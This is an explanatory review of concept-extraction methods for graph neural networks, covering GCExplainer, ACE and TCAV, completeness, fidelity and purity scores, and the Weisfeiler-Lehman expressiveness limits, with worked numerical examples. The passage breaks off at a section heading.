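# Concept extraction for graph neural networks

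## What a concept extractor takes in and gives back

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that works on graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds; in a social network, the nodes are people and the edges link those who are in contact. After training on enough examples, a GNN can predict whether a molecule causes mutations or which group a person belongs to, but the prediction comes without an explanation. Although anyone can inspect the numbers inside the network, they are hard to interpret.

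Concept extraction is one way to find out what a graph neural network (GNN) has learned from its data. A concept extractor takes a trained GNN and its training graphs, and returns groups of graphs, or of parts of graphs, that the network appears to treat alike. Each group is called a "concept", although it is only a set of examples with no name or meaning yet. A person who looks through the examples may notice that every molecule has a ring and propose "contains a ring" as the meaning, but this is a separate step, and the proposal can be wrong.

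### How the network turns a graph into vectors

A graph $G=(V,E)$ has a set of nodes $V$ and a set of edges $E$. Every node $v$ starts with a list of numbers $X_v$, its features; for an atom these might encode the chemical element. The network then updates all the nodes in a series of layers. At each layer a node gathers the current vectors of its neighbours, condenses them into one, and merges the result with its own vector. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, give the general form of this update, which fits on one line:

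$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}^{(\ell)}\Big(h_v^{(\ell-1)},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(\ell)}\big(\{h_u^{(\ell-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of nodes that share an edge with $v$, $\ell$ is the layer number, and $h_v^{(0)} = X_v$. The two functions differ between types of network. AGGREGATE may add the neighbours' vectors, average them, or take the largest value in each position, and the update also contains trainable weights. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) fitted at least eight existing models into one such scheme, called message passing.

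A chain of three nodes, a–b–c, shows how information travels. Suppose their features are 1, 0 and 0, and each layer adds the neighbours' numbers to the node's own. After one layer the values are 1, 1 and 0; after two they are 2, 2 and 1. Information from a has now reached c, two edges away. In general, a node's vector after $L$ layers depends only on its $L$-hop neighbourhood (the part of the graph within $L$ edges of it). A node's vector at a given layer is its activation vector there, and the space containing all these vectors is the layer's activation space.

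What happens next depends on the task. In node classification each node has a label, and the network predicts it from that node's final vector. In graph classification the label belongs to the whole graph, so the network needs one vector for all of it, and a pooling step supplies this:

$$h_G = \mathrm{READOUT}\big(\{h_v^{(L)} : v \in V\}\big)$$

READOUT can be as simple as a sum or a mean. It must give the same result regardless of the order of the nodes, since a graph has no first or last node.

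### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation identifies the part of one input that is responsible for one output. *GNNExplainer* (2019), for instance, returns a small subgraph around a node and a small subset of the node features. This explanation holds only for that node. *Prototype-Based Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that, to explain the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, someone would still have to extract the patterns common to many local explanations and then aggregate them.

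A global explanation aims to describe this overall behaviour directly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) surveyed the field in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* and found only one global method, XGNN, which generates artificial graphs that score highly for a chosen class. They noted that it gives experts less to check than local explanations, which they must go through one input at a time, but that the patterns it generates may not exist in the real world. Concept extractors avoid this problem because their output consists of actual training graphs or pieces of them.

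*GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) presents its groups of nodes as global explanations, but *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) lists the same method among the local ones. This is probably because the two papers require different things of a global explanation. A set of groups covers the whole dataset, but Azzolin and colleagues also want a global explanation to state which combination of groups leads to which class.

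### The definition

The formal statement of the task comes from Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2023), in *GCI*, a framework for testing descriptions of concepts:

$$f_{ext}(G, M) = \{G_1, \ldots, G_m\}$$

In this formula, $G$ now stands for the set of training graphs instead of a single graph. $M$ is the model trained on them, and each $G_i$ is a subset of $G$ that represents one concept. The output is therefore a set of sets. Six graphs have 64 subsets, including the empty one, and an extractor picks out a few of them.

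This definition is very permissive. The groups may overlap, and some graphs may belong to no group. Even assigning graphs to groups at random would qualify, and Kazhdan and colleagues use a random shuffle of this sort as a baseline. Whether the groups are related to $M$ therefore depends entirely on how an extractor forms them, and most extractors connect them to $M$ through the activation vectors.

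Some datasets contain only one graph, and a set of one graph has no interesting subsets. BA-Shapes, a common test case for node classification, is a single graph of 700 nodes. Treating it as a collection of neighbourhoods, one for each node, turns $G$ into a set of 700 small overlapping graphs. This is justified because, in message passing, the neighbourhood from which a GNN computes a node's vector fully determines the prediction at that node, as *GNNExplainer* sets out. Magister and colleagues group the nodes by their vectors and then draw each node's $n$-hop neighbourhood, where the user chooses $n$. The picture may omit nodes that influenced the vector if $n$ is smaller than the number of layers, and may include nodes that could not have influenced it if $n$ is larger.

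Concept extractors differ in what they group. Magister and colleagues group nodes, even when the task is to classify whole graphs. Kazhdan and colleagues apply the same technique to entire graphs. Azzolin and colleagues group the subgraphs marked as important in local explanations.

Extractors also differ in how they measure similarity and choose the number of groups. The obvious measure of similarity is distance in the model's activation space, but Azzolin and colleagues train a second GNN to embed the subgraphs in a separate space and measure distances there. Magister and colleagues let the user choose the number of groups with the help of plots and scores, whereas Azzolin and colleagues use the smallest number that scores well enough on held-out data.

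Finally, someone has to look at the groups, and each may have hundreds of members, so Magister and colleagues show the five nearest to the centre. This is sensible, but it favours the extractor, because the members at the edge are the most likely to differ from the rest.

### Six coloured graphs

The commonest grouping procedure is k-means. The user chooses a number $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ centres in the space. It assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to make the within-group squared error small:

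$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ \sum_{x \in C_i} \lVert x - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

where $C_i$ is the $i$-th group and $\mu_i$ its mean. Every vector ends up in exactly one group, so k-means yields concepts that neither overlap nor leave anything out.

Suppose the training set has two blue graphs, two red and two yellow, and a trained GNN gives them these activation vectors: (1, 0) for each blue graph, (0, 1) for each red one and (0, 1.2) for each yellow one. With $k=2$, the best grouping puts the red and yellow graphs in one group and the blue graphs in the other. The centre of the red and yellow group is (0, 1.1), each of its four members lies 0.1 away, and the total squared error is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. Grouping blue with red instead would give an error of 2.0. With $k=3$, each colour has its own group and the error is 0.

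A common rule of thumb is to raise $k$, the number of groups, until the error stops falling steeply. The error is about 2.99 with one group, and nearly all of the fall comes at $k=2$. A user who follows the rule will therefore stop there and report two concepts, even though the data have three colours.

Kazhdan and colleagues built a full-size dataset of this kind with 1,000 random graphs, half of them blue, a quarter red and a quarter yellow. Blue graphs formed one class, and red and yellow graphs together formed the other. They set $k$ to 3 because they knew there were three colours, and the resulting groups matched the colours almost perfectly. The network had separated red from yellow even though the task didn't require it.

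If the model had mapped both the red and the yellow graphs to (0, 1), only two distinct points would remain, and no choice of $k$ could separate red from yellow. Four identical vectors lie at the same distance from every centre, so any split among them would be arbitrary. The groups therefore show which graphs the model treats alike, and these can differ from the ones that look alike to a person.

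Some of these mergers are unavoidable, whatever the training. If a network averages over neighbours and all nodes in a graph have the same features, a node with two neighbours and a node with three receive the same result, because the average of two identical vectors equals the average of three. Xu and colleagues prove a more general limit using the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, a classical procedure that repeatedly relabels each node according to its own label and those of its neighbours. If the test cannot separate two graphs, no GNN that works by aggregating neighbours can separate them either. An extractor that relies on the vectors of such a network has the same limit.

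The opposite error is also possible. In the first version of the example, the network's last step could place its boundary at 1.1 on the second coordinate and give red and yellow different labels. The two-group solution would then join graphs that the model distinguishes in its output. Closeness in activation space is fairly good evidence that the model treats two graphs alike, but someone has to check it against the model's predictions.

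### Completeness, fidelity and purity

Three scores recur in the literature. For the first two, let $c(g)$ be the prediction of a simple classifier that knows only which concept graph $g$ belongs to, let $y$ be the true label and $M(g)$ the model's prediction, and let $N$ be the number of graphs (or nodes) in the test:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[c(g_i) = y_i] \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[c(g_i) = M(g_i)]$$

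The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ in only one term, because completeness compares the concepts with the labels while fidelity compares them with the model.

Suppose the task for the six graphs is now to name the colour, so that there are three classes. If the model separates the colours and answers correctly, but the extractor uses $k=2$, the classifier can do no better than guess one colour for the whole joint group. It then gets four of the six graphs right, whether scored against the labels or the model's answers. If the model has instead merged red with yellow and answers "red" for all four, the classifier still matches only four of the six labels, but it matches all six of the model's answers.

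| What the model does | Groups | Completeness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates red from yellow | 2 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Separates red from yellow | 3 | 6/6 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 |
| Merges red with yellow | 2 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 6/6 = 1 |

In the last row, the extractor describes the model perfectly, and completeness is low because of the model's own errors. High completeness, in turn, can overstate how well the extractor describes the model. Magister and colleagues, who use a decision tree as the classifier, report a completeness of 0.967 on REDDIT-BINARY, a collection of online discussion threads, where the GNN had an accuracy of 0.899. A classifier can only be more accurate than the model if the two disagree on some examples, so such a score shows that the concepts suit the task but not how closely they follow the network.

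The original completeness score was more elaborate. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to know how well one could recover a model's predictions from its concepts. They mapped the concept scores back into the activation space, ran the remaining layers of the model on the result, and computed

$$\eta = \frac{\text{best accuracy from the concepts} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{chance}}$$

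Both accuracies are measured against the true labels, despite the stated purpose. Dividing by the model's own accuracy does take the model into account to some extent. With three equally common colours, chance is 1/3, so the first row of the table would score (0.67 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.5, and the last row would score 1. But the ratio compares only totals, so a classifier and a model could each be right about four graphs without being right about the same four.

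Yeh and colleagues also use an example to show that completeness is a property of a set of concepts, not of each concept in it. In the example, the label depends on whether an odd or even number of $m$ random yes-or-no features are present. Someone who knows all but one of the features can only guess the label, so those $m-1$ concepts have a completeness of 0. Adding the missing one raises completeness to 1.

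"Fidelity" has a second meaning in the literature on local explanations, where it measures how much a network's accuracy or predicted probability drops when part of the input is removed, rather than how often two classifiers agree. In the survey by Yuan and colleagues, Fidelity+ is the drop after removing the features that an explanation marks as important, and Fidelity− is the drop after keeping only those features. If a network gives a molecule a probability of 0.90 for its class, 0.30 without the marked subgraph and 0.85 with the marked subgraph alone, Fidelity+ is 0.60 and Fidelity− is 0.05. A good explanation has a high Fidelity+ and a low Fidelity−.

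Purity concerns the inside of a single group: how alike are its members? Magister and colleagues introduced it as a graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes (adding or deleting a node or an edge, for example) that turns one member into another. Two identical graphs have a distance of 0, and an extra edge in one of them makes it 1, so low values are good and 0 means a pure concept. The edit distance is expensive to compute, and Azzolin and colleagues replaced it with a count. They label every member by the motif it contains, a motif being a small recurring subgraph, and take the share of the commonest label:

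$$\text{purity}(C_i) = \frac{\text{members of } C_i \text{ with the most frequent label}}{|C_i|}$$

If eight of the ten subgraphs in a group are nitro groups, the group's purity is 0.8, where 1 is the best value. The two scales run in opposite directions and can give conflicting results for the same group. The joint red-and-yellow group has a purity of 2/4 = 0.5 by colour label, but if its four graphs have the same shape, an edit distance that counts only nodes and edges is 0, the best value. Purity is also hard to interpret without the number of groups, because an extractor that puts every graph in its own group gets perfect purity on either scale.

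### Planted motifs and mutagenic molecules

An extractor is easier to judge on data whose groups are known in advance. Researchers often build such data from Barabási-Albert graphs, random graphs that grow one node at a time. Each new node is more likely to attach to nodes that already have many edges, which produces a few highly connected hubs among many nodes with few connections. The experimenter then attaches motifs to this base and labels the nodes according to them. In BA-Shapes, the base has 300 nodes and carries 80 copies of a five-node "house" (a square with a roof), for a total of 700 nodes, plus 70 random extra edges. The network has to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as part of the base.

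In the standard versions that Yuan and colleagues describe, every node has the same features, a vector of ones, so that only the structure can carry information. A network that took plain averages could not tell the nodes apart, because averaging identical vectors gives the same result everywhere. The usual graph convolutional network can pick up differences in connectivity because it weights each neighbour by the number of edges at both nodes.

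Planted motifs are a convenient but imperfect way to check an extractor's output. Yuan and colleagues call them reasonable approximations of the truth, since a trained GNN may not have learned the rule the experimenter used to make the labels. An extractor that doesn't return the house may have failed, or it may have correctly identified something else that the network relies on. Yuan and colleagues also warn that the relationship between graphs and labels in such data is simple, perhaps too simple to test an extractor thoroughly.

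Mutagenicity is the real dataset that appears most often alongside these artificial ones. It consists of 4,337 molecules, each labeled as mutagenic or not based on its effect on the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Known signs of mutagenicity include nitro groups (NO₂, one nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms) and three or more fused rings. According to Azzolin and colleagues, most earlier work on the dataset looked only for the nitro group, because most methods struggle to find the compounds with more than two rings.

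If an extractor returns a clean set of subgraphs containing nitro groups, that is only weak evidence that the network has learned the concept. The set matches chemical knowledge, but nitro groups also look alike, so a procedure that sorted molecules by shape without using the network could have produced the same set. Attributing the concept to the network requires evidence from its predictions, such as high fidelity or a change in the output when the nitro group is removed.

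## How extraction from images works and what changes with graphs

Researchers developed concept extraction for image classifiers before they applied it to graphs. Magister and colleagues adapted their method from an image method called ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), and took their completeness score from Yeh and colleagues. Parts of this work carry over easily to graphs, but others depend on properties of images that graphs lack.

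### ACE step by step

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) presents ACE, a method that explains one class of a trained image classifier at a time. For example, given a few dozen pictures of police vans, ACE returns groups of image pieces. Each group represents a concept and has a score for its effect on the prediction "police van". Ideally, each piece means something on its own, the pieces in a group look alike, and the concept matters for the prediction.

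The experiments used Inception-V3, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of the photo collection ImageNet. For each of 100 classes, ACE processed 50 images in four steps:

1. Cut each image into 15, 50 and 80 segments (patches of neighbouring pixels that look similar), to capture whole objects as well as parts and textures. This gives 145 segments per image and 7,250 for the class.
2. Bring each segment to the network's input size, run the network on it and record the activation vector at a late layer.
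3. Group the vectors by k-means with $k=25$. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre, and discard clusters whose segments come from only one or a few images.
4. Score the effect of each remaining cluster on the class.

The discarding in step 3 removes clusters that form by coincidence. If one police van is parked on a lawn, the many segments of that lawn form a cluster, even though grass has little to do with police vans. Discarding also makes the groups look more uniform, as does showing only the members nearest to the centre.

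Step 4 uses TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, devised it for concepts that a person defines by collecting examples, such as pictures of stripes. They train a linear classifier to separate the activation vectors of the examples from those of random images. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the examples, is the concept's vector $v$. The directional derivative then tells us whether the score for a class would rise if an image's activation vector moved slightly in that direction:

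$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation vector of image $x$, and $h_k$ is the part of the network that turns this vector into a score for class $k$. The gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how fast the class score changes with each number in the vector. If the gradient is (2, −1) and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), then $S$ = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards the concept raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S$ is positive. If 40 of 50 zebra images have a positive $S$ for stripes, the TCAV score is 0.8.

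Even a meaningless set of images yields some vector $v$, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training with different random images, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each derivative, not its size. *Best of both worlds* (2021) points out that even a large derivative shows only that the gradient aligns with the concept, not how much the concept contributed to the decision. Yeh and colleagues add that the score can miss concepts that work in combination. Suppose a network outputs $a + b - 2ab$, which is 1 when exactly one of the features $a$ and $b$ is present and 0 otherwise. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $1-2b$, which is positive when $b$ is absent and negative when it is present. If half the images in the class have only $a$ and half have only $b$, the TCAV score for $a$ is 0.5. An irrelevant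 concept would get the same score, although nobody can predict this class without knowing whether $a$ is present.

Researchers still use both TCAV and ACE. *FastCAV* (2025) introduced a faster way to compute concept vectors and tested it with both methods, which gave explanations similar to those from the slower computation.

### What people recognised

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's groups on 30 people. In the first study, participants had to find the odd one out among six images. On average, they answered 14.9 of 15 questions correctly for ACE's concepts and 14.6 for hand-labelled concepts. Both scores are close to the maximum, so the difference means little, but ACE's groups were clearly coherent.

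In the second study, participants saw four segments from one concept next to four random segments from the same class, and chose the concept as the more meaningful set an average of 14.3 times out of 15. They agreed much less on what the segments showed. When they described their choice in one word, only 56% on average used the most frequent word or a synonym.

Ghorbani and colleagues also changed the images to find out whether the network relied on the concepts, which neither study had tested. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. They also pasted segments from a class's four top concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. The top concept for basketball was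 the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images the researchers checked.

### Searching for a complete set

Even ten concepts with high TCAV scores may be too few to account for a network's predictions, so Yeh and colleagues search for the whole set at once. Each concept is a direction in activation space, and a part of an image scores highly on it if the part's activation vector points the same way. Training adjusts the directions, together with a small extra network that maps the scores back into activation space, to maximize completeness, which is how well the concepts account for the original network's predictions. A complete set may still be hard to interpret, so another term in the training objective rewards directions close to their nearest image parts and far from each other.

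Yeh and colleagues measure the importance of each concept with a score called ConceptSHAP. The score is the average gain in completeness from adding that concept, taken over every order in which the concepts can be added one at a time. In the example with $a$ and $b$, either feature alone has a completeness of 0 and the two together have 1, so each gets a score of 0.5.

The user study used artificial images with up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the labels. Twenty graduate students took part, with eight testing each method. For each concept, they looked at the ten nearest image parts and named the most common shape.

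| Method | Relevant shapes identified, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 |
| Principal component analysis (directions of greatest variation) | 3.875 |
| k-means | 3.75 |
| ACE, with patches | 3.0 |
| ACE, with segments | 2.75 |

The test somewhat favours the winner, because several of the labels depend on combinations such as "exactly one of these two shapes", which TCAV handles badly. The k-means result matters most for graphs, because Magister and colleagues later used plain k-means on GNNs. In this test, k-means missed more than one of the five relevant shapes on average, even though the images were very simple.

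*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) notes that the extra network can take a long time to train. Magister and colleagues avoid this by predicting the labels with a decision tree. But the decision tree leaves out the model's own later layers, which Yeh and colleagues had kept in the calculation so that the score would reflect the model.

### Cutting a piece out of a graph

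ACE has to run the network on isolated image pieces. An enlarged patch of wheel looks unusual, but most of its pixels still have their usual neighbours. Cutting a piece out of a graph, however, removes some of the edges along which the network passes messages.

Suppose a nitro group is attached to a carbon atom, every atom starts with a value of 1, and each layer of the network adds the neighbours' values to each atom's own. In the whole molecule, the nitrogen has three neighbours (two oxygens and the carbon), so its value after one layer is 4. In the nitro group alone, it has only the two oxygens, so its value is 3. Each oxygen has a value of 2 after one layer in both cases, but after two layers it has 6 in the molecule and 5 in the fragment. Two layers are therefore enough to change the value of every atom in the fragment.

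The network may also not have been trained on any graph like the fragment. *GInX-Eval* (2023) gives an example from a GNN trained on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules. The fragments that explanation methods extracted from a toxic molecule lay closer to the non-toxic molecules in the network's embedding space. A fragment may not be a valid molecule, and at least one of the graph methods described later returns invalid ones.

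*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) lists several remedies, including retraining the model on graphs with parts removed and masking messages while leaving the edges in place. Retraining makes the fragments more like the graphs the model was trained on, but it produces a different network from the one we wanted to explain.

Adding a concept to a graph is no easier than isolating one. Yeh and colleagues also applied their method to film reviews. They appended typical phrases from a negative concept to the test reviews, and the average predicted score fell from 0.516 to 0.103. A phrase can go at the end of any review, but a nitro group has to attach to a particular atom, and different choices of atom produce different molecules.

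### Clustering first and drawing later

Graph methods can avoid cutting up the input, because a node's vector already summarises its neighbourhood. Magister and colleagues cluster the nodes before drawing the subgraphs, so the network only processes complete graphs.

Yeh and colleagues had done something similar with images. In their VGG-16 example, one pass of the network over an image 224 pixels wide gives 49 vectors, each summarising a square 164 pixels wide. The squares all have the same size and shape, whereas neighbourhoods in a graph vary in both. The one-hop neighbourhood of a node at the end of a chain contains two nodes, and that of a hub with 40 neighbours contains 41.

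The drawback of the new order is that a drawn neighbourhood shows only where the information in a vector could have come from, whereas the segment displayed in ACE is the input that produced the vector. A node's vector might depend almost entirely on one atom out of twenty in the drawing. ACE also cuts its segments at three sizes, while a node's vector at a given layer draws only on nodes within a fixed distance.

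### Judging whether the pieces are alike

Most people would recognise ten patches of wheel at a glance, and Kazhdan and colleagues use wheels to illustrate how people interpret image concepts. Graphs are harder to compare by eye because two drawings of the same graph can look completely different. Comparing two graphs exactly requires matching the nodes of one to the nodes of the other. There are 3,628,800 ways to do this for two graphs of ten nodes, and about 1.3 trillion for two graphs of fifteen. A good algorithm can skip many of them, but the exact edit distance still takes a lot of computation, and a group of 40 subgraphs has 780 pairs to compare. Kazhdan and colleagues consider computing the exact edit distance infeasible for large numbers of graphs.

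For images, there is also some evidence that distances in activation space match human judgement. Ghorbani and colleagues rely on *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018). For that study, people made 484,000 judgements, each time seeing a small image patch and two distorted versions and choosing the version closer to the original. People disagree with each other, so even a human would score only 73.9% on average against these answers. Three trained networks scored between 67.0% and 68.9%, and three older formulas scored about 63%. Untrained networks did much worse, so the match depends on training.

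This evidence supports ACE less directly than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues compared distorted versions of the same patch, and chose patches only 64 pixels wide to keep the focus on low-level similarity. But ACE needs distances that are small between similar parts of different objects, such as the wheels of two different vans. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) also questioned whether such a measure needs deep features, and cited evidence that networks that classify more accurately can match human judgement less well.

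The support for graphs is weaker still. Magister and colleagues justify clustering in the activation space by citing the image study. Xu and colleagues argue that a GNN can learn to place similar structures close together, but they did not compare its distances with people's judgements. One simple test would be to show chemists a subgraph and two alternatives, ask which alternative is more similar, and check whether the GNN's distances agree. Without such evidence, the idea that nearby vectors belong to neighbourhoods a person would find similar rests on an analogy with images. If it is false, the clusters could still describe the network correctly, but people would find them hard to name.

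### Two triangles and a ring

Xu and colleagues proved a limit that is specific to graphs. No standard message-passing network can tell apart two graphs that the Weisfeiler-Lehman test (also spelled Weisfeiler-Leman) cannot tell apart.

In this test, each node's label is a colour that initially stands for its features. After each round, two nodes share a colour only if they had the same colour before and their neighbours had the same colours, counting repeats. The rounds continue until no group of same-coloured nodes splits any further. If some colour then appears on more nodes in one graph than in the other, the graphs are different. If all the numbers match, the test is inconclusive, as *Graph Neural Networks with Precomputed Node Features* (2022) explains.

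The smallest standard example compares two separate triangles with a single ring of six nodes. Both graphs have six nodes and six edges, every node has two neighbours, and all the features are identical. In the network that adds neighbours' numbers to a node's own, every node starts at 1, moves to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 after one layer and to 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 after two. The same holds for any other message-passing network. If all twelve nodes have the vector $h$ at one layer, then at the next layer each of them has

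$$h' = \mathrm{COMBINE}\big(h,\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}(\{h, h\})\big)$$

The nodes start out equal, so they stay equal at every layer. READOUT then receives six copies of the same vector for either graph, so the network must make the same prediction for both.

A GNN computes a node's vector from its computation tree, the unrolled tree of neighbours. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses these trees to show that message passing cannot separate such graphs. Three steps around a triangle lead back to the starting node, while three steps around the ring lead to the opposite node. The tree does not record whether a node has appeared before, so it is the same in both cases.

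All twelve vectors are identical, so no clustering can separate the triangles from the ring. The problem is visible in the drawings. With $n=1$, a node from a triangle is drawn with its triangle and a node from the ring with a chain of three nodes, giving an edit distance of 1. With $n=2$, the chain has five nodes and the distance is 5 (remove one edge, then add two nodes and two edges). Magister and colleagues suggest that a high edit distance within a group may mean that $k$ is too small, but here no value of $k$ would help. The group still describes the network correctly, because the network cannot distinguish the two graphs.

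*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that the same problem can occur with real molecules. Decalin consists of two six-carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl of two five-carbon rings joined by a bond. Both have ten carbon atoms and 18 hydrogen atoms. In each molecule, two carbons are bonded to each other and have three carbon neighbours each, while the other eight have two each. If the features encode only the elements, the colouring gives the same counts for both molecules, and the network cannot distinguish six-carbon rings from five-carbon ones. More generally, *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* lists the length of the shortest cycle and the total number of cycles among the properties that message passing cannot determine. This is a problem for concept extraction because ring structures are among the first things a chemist would look for in a group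 of molecules.

In practice, the limit often makes little difference. *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (2022) found that the test separates a large fraction of the graphs in most datasets, and that the best accuracy it allows is at or near 100%. Informative features also help. If one node in the ring and one node in the triangles are oxygen and all the others are carbon, two rounds of colouring are enough to separate the graphs, because the two carbons next to the oxygen are neighbours of each other in the triangle but not in the ring.

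Some networks also go beyond the limit, for example by giving nodes random features or information about their position, or by operating on groups of nodes, which requires more compute. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* recommends checking whether a task is subject to the limit before using such a model. The same check is useful in concept extraction. If a group contains visibly different structures, running the colouring test on them takes little compute and shows whether a larger $k$ could separate them.

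## GCExplainer: clustering the activations of nodes

GCExplainer (Graph Concept Explainer) brought concept extraction to GNNs in 2021. Magister and colleagues adapted ACE to cluster the activation vectors of nodes instead of image segments. The method needs no labelled concepts and no further training of the network.

### From vectors to drawings

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on the whole dataset and record every node's vector at the last message-passing layer.
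2. Group the vectors by k-means, with a value of $k$ that the user chooses. Each cluster is a concept.
3. For each cluster, take the five nodes nearest the centre and draw the $n$-hop neighbourhood of each. The user also chooses $n$.
4. Look at the drawings and the scores, and try other values of $k$ and $n$ if necessary.

Magister and colleagues use the last message-passing layer because they expect later layers to represent the nodes better. They cluster the raw vectors, without reducing their dimensions first, to avoid losing information. They prefer k-means because it groups similar vectors wherever the nodes are in the graph. A concept should collect nodes of the same kind from many places, such as the tops of 80 different houses, rather than the five nodes of one house.

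The two settings do different things. Changing $k$ changes the concepts themselves, while changing $n$ only changes how much of the surroundings appears in the drawings. To choose $k$, the user can plot the vectors and count the visible clusters, compare completeness scores, or use a silhouette plot. The silhouette of a point compares $a$, its average distance to the other members of its cluster, with $b$, its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster:

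$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If $a=1$ and $b=4$, then $s=0.75$, and the point fits its cluster well. A value near 0 means that the point lies between two clusters, and a negative value means that it is closer to another cluster than to its own.

### Explaining a prediction

To explain the prediction for a single node, the user finds the cluster that contains its vector and looks at drawings of the cluster's members. The members nearest the centre show what is typical of the concept. The user can also draw the members nearest the node in question, which helps when $k$ is too small and the cluster mixes several kinds of node. For the top node of a house in BA-Shapes, both options show the house and the edge that attaches it to the base graph. For the same kind of node, GNNExplainer marked the middle nodes of the house and part of the base. Magister and colleagues consider their own explanation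 easier to understand, but they base this on their reading of the drawings and did not test it on users.

GCExplainer explains a whole graph by counting how many of its nodes belong to each concept. One graph in Mutagenicity has 53 nodes, which belong to 6 of the 30 concepts. The most common concept covers 33 of the nodes, and its drawings show a row of carbon atoms with hydrogen atoms attached. Viewing this concept together with the second most common one shows that the row is part of a ring.

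Such a count can be misleading, because in this network a concept's frequency is a poor guide to its influence. The READOUT step takes the largest value in each of 30 positions, so each number in the graph's vector can come from a single atom. Thirty-three atoms with identical vectors have the same effect on the prediction as one such atom. A nitro group has only three atoms and would rank low in the count, yet any one of them could determine several of the 30 values.

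*Subgraph Concept Networks* (Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues, 2026) describes a related limitation, which is that concepts of this kind explain only the node vectors, and pooling obscures how those vectors lead to the prediction for a graph. The paper attributes the problem to mean pooling, which dilutes the signal of a few informative nodes. Mean pooling cannot be the whole explanation, since the networks in the 2021 experiments used max pooling.

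### Seven datasets

The main test case is BA-Shapes, the graph of 700 nodes with 80 attached houses. Its four classes are the base (300 nodes) and the top (80), middle (160) and bottom (160) of a house. Always predicting "base" would give 43% accuracy. The edge that attaches a house to the base makes the house asymmetric, so a network can distinguish a middle node on the near side from one on the far side, although both have the same label.

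Four other artificial datasets are built in a similar way. BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs and has eight classes, because the network must also determine which community a node belongs to. Its nodes have features that indicate their community. BA-Grid replaces the houses with three-by-three grids of nodes. Tree-Cycles attaches 80 cycles to a binary tree, and Tree-Grid attaches grids to the same kind of tree.

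The two real datasets are collections of graphs. In Mutagenicity, each graph is a molecule. In REDDIT-BINARY, each graph is an online discussion, where nodes are users and edges link users who interacted. The task is to distinguish discussions in which many users react to a topic from those in which a few experts answer many questions, which makes each expert the centre of a star.

For each dataset, Magister and colleagues trained a graph convolutional network on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The table gives completeness next to the network's own accuracy. The last column shows purity as a graph edit distance, where 0 is best, with the range over the concepts in brackets.

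| Dataset | $k$ | Completeness | Model accuracy | Mean edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 10 | 0.964 | 0.956 | 3.375 (0–10) |
| BA-Community | 30 | 0.678 | 0.990 | 4.923 (1–11) |
| BA-Grid | 10 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.000 (0–0) |
| Tree-Cycles | 10 | 0.949 | 0.955 | 1.167 (0–4) |
| Tree-Grid | 10 | 0.965 | 0.957 | 3.100 (0–8.5) |
| Mutagenicity | 30 | 0.713 | 0.869 | 6.968 (0–14.5) |
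| REDDIT-BINARY | 30 | 0.967 | 0.899 | 5.400 (0–14) |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. In the paper's appendix, the accuracies for BA-Community and BA-Grid are swapped (0.952 and 0.990). The paper's abstract and the one Magister and colleagues published on a 2021 workshop page both give an average completeness of 0.753, but the seven values in the table average 0.891.

The drawings for BA-Shapes are convincing. One concept consists of bottom nodes, each shown in its house, and another consists of top nodes in houses that have the attaching edge. Two other concepts distinguish nodes on the near side of the house from nodes on the far side. The results on real data are less clear. Several concepts in Mutagenicity contain rings, but one of them mixes molecules from both classes, and a nitro group appears in only one of the drawings. In REDDIT-BINARY, two concepts look almost the same, and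 Magister and colleagues distinguish them by the class label printed above the drawings.

### What completeness says about the network

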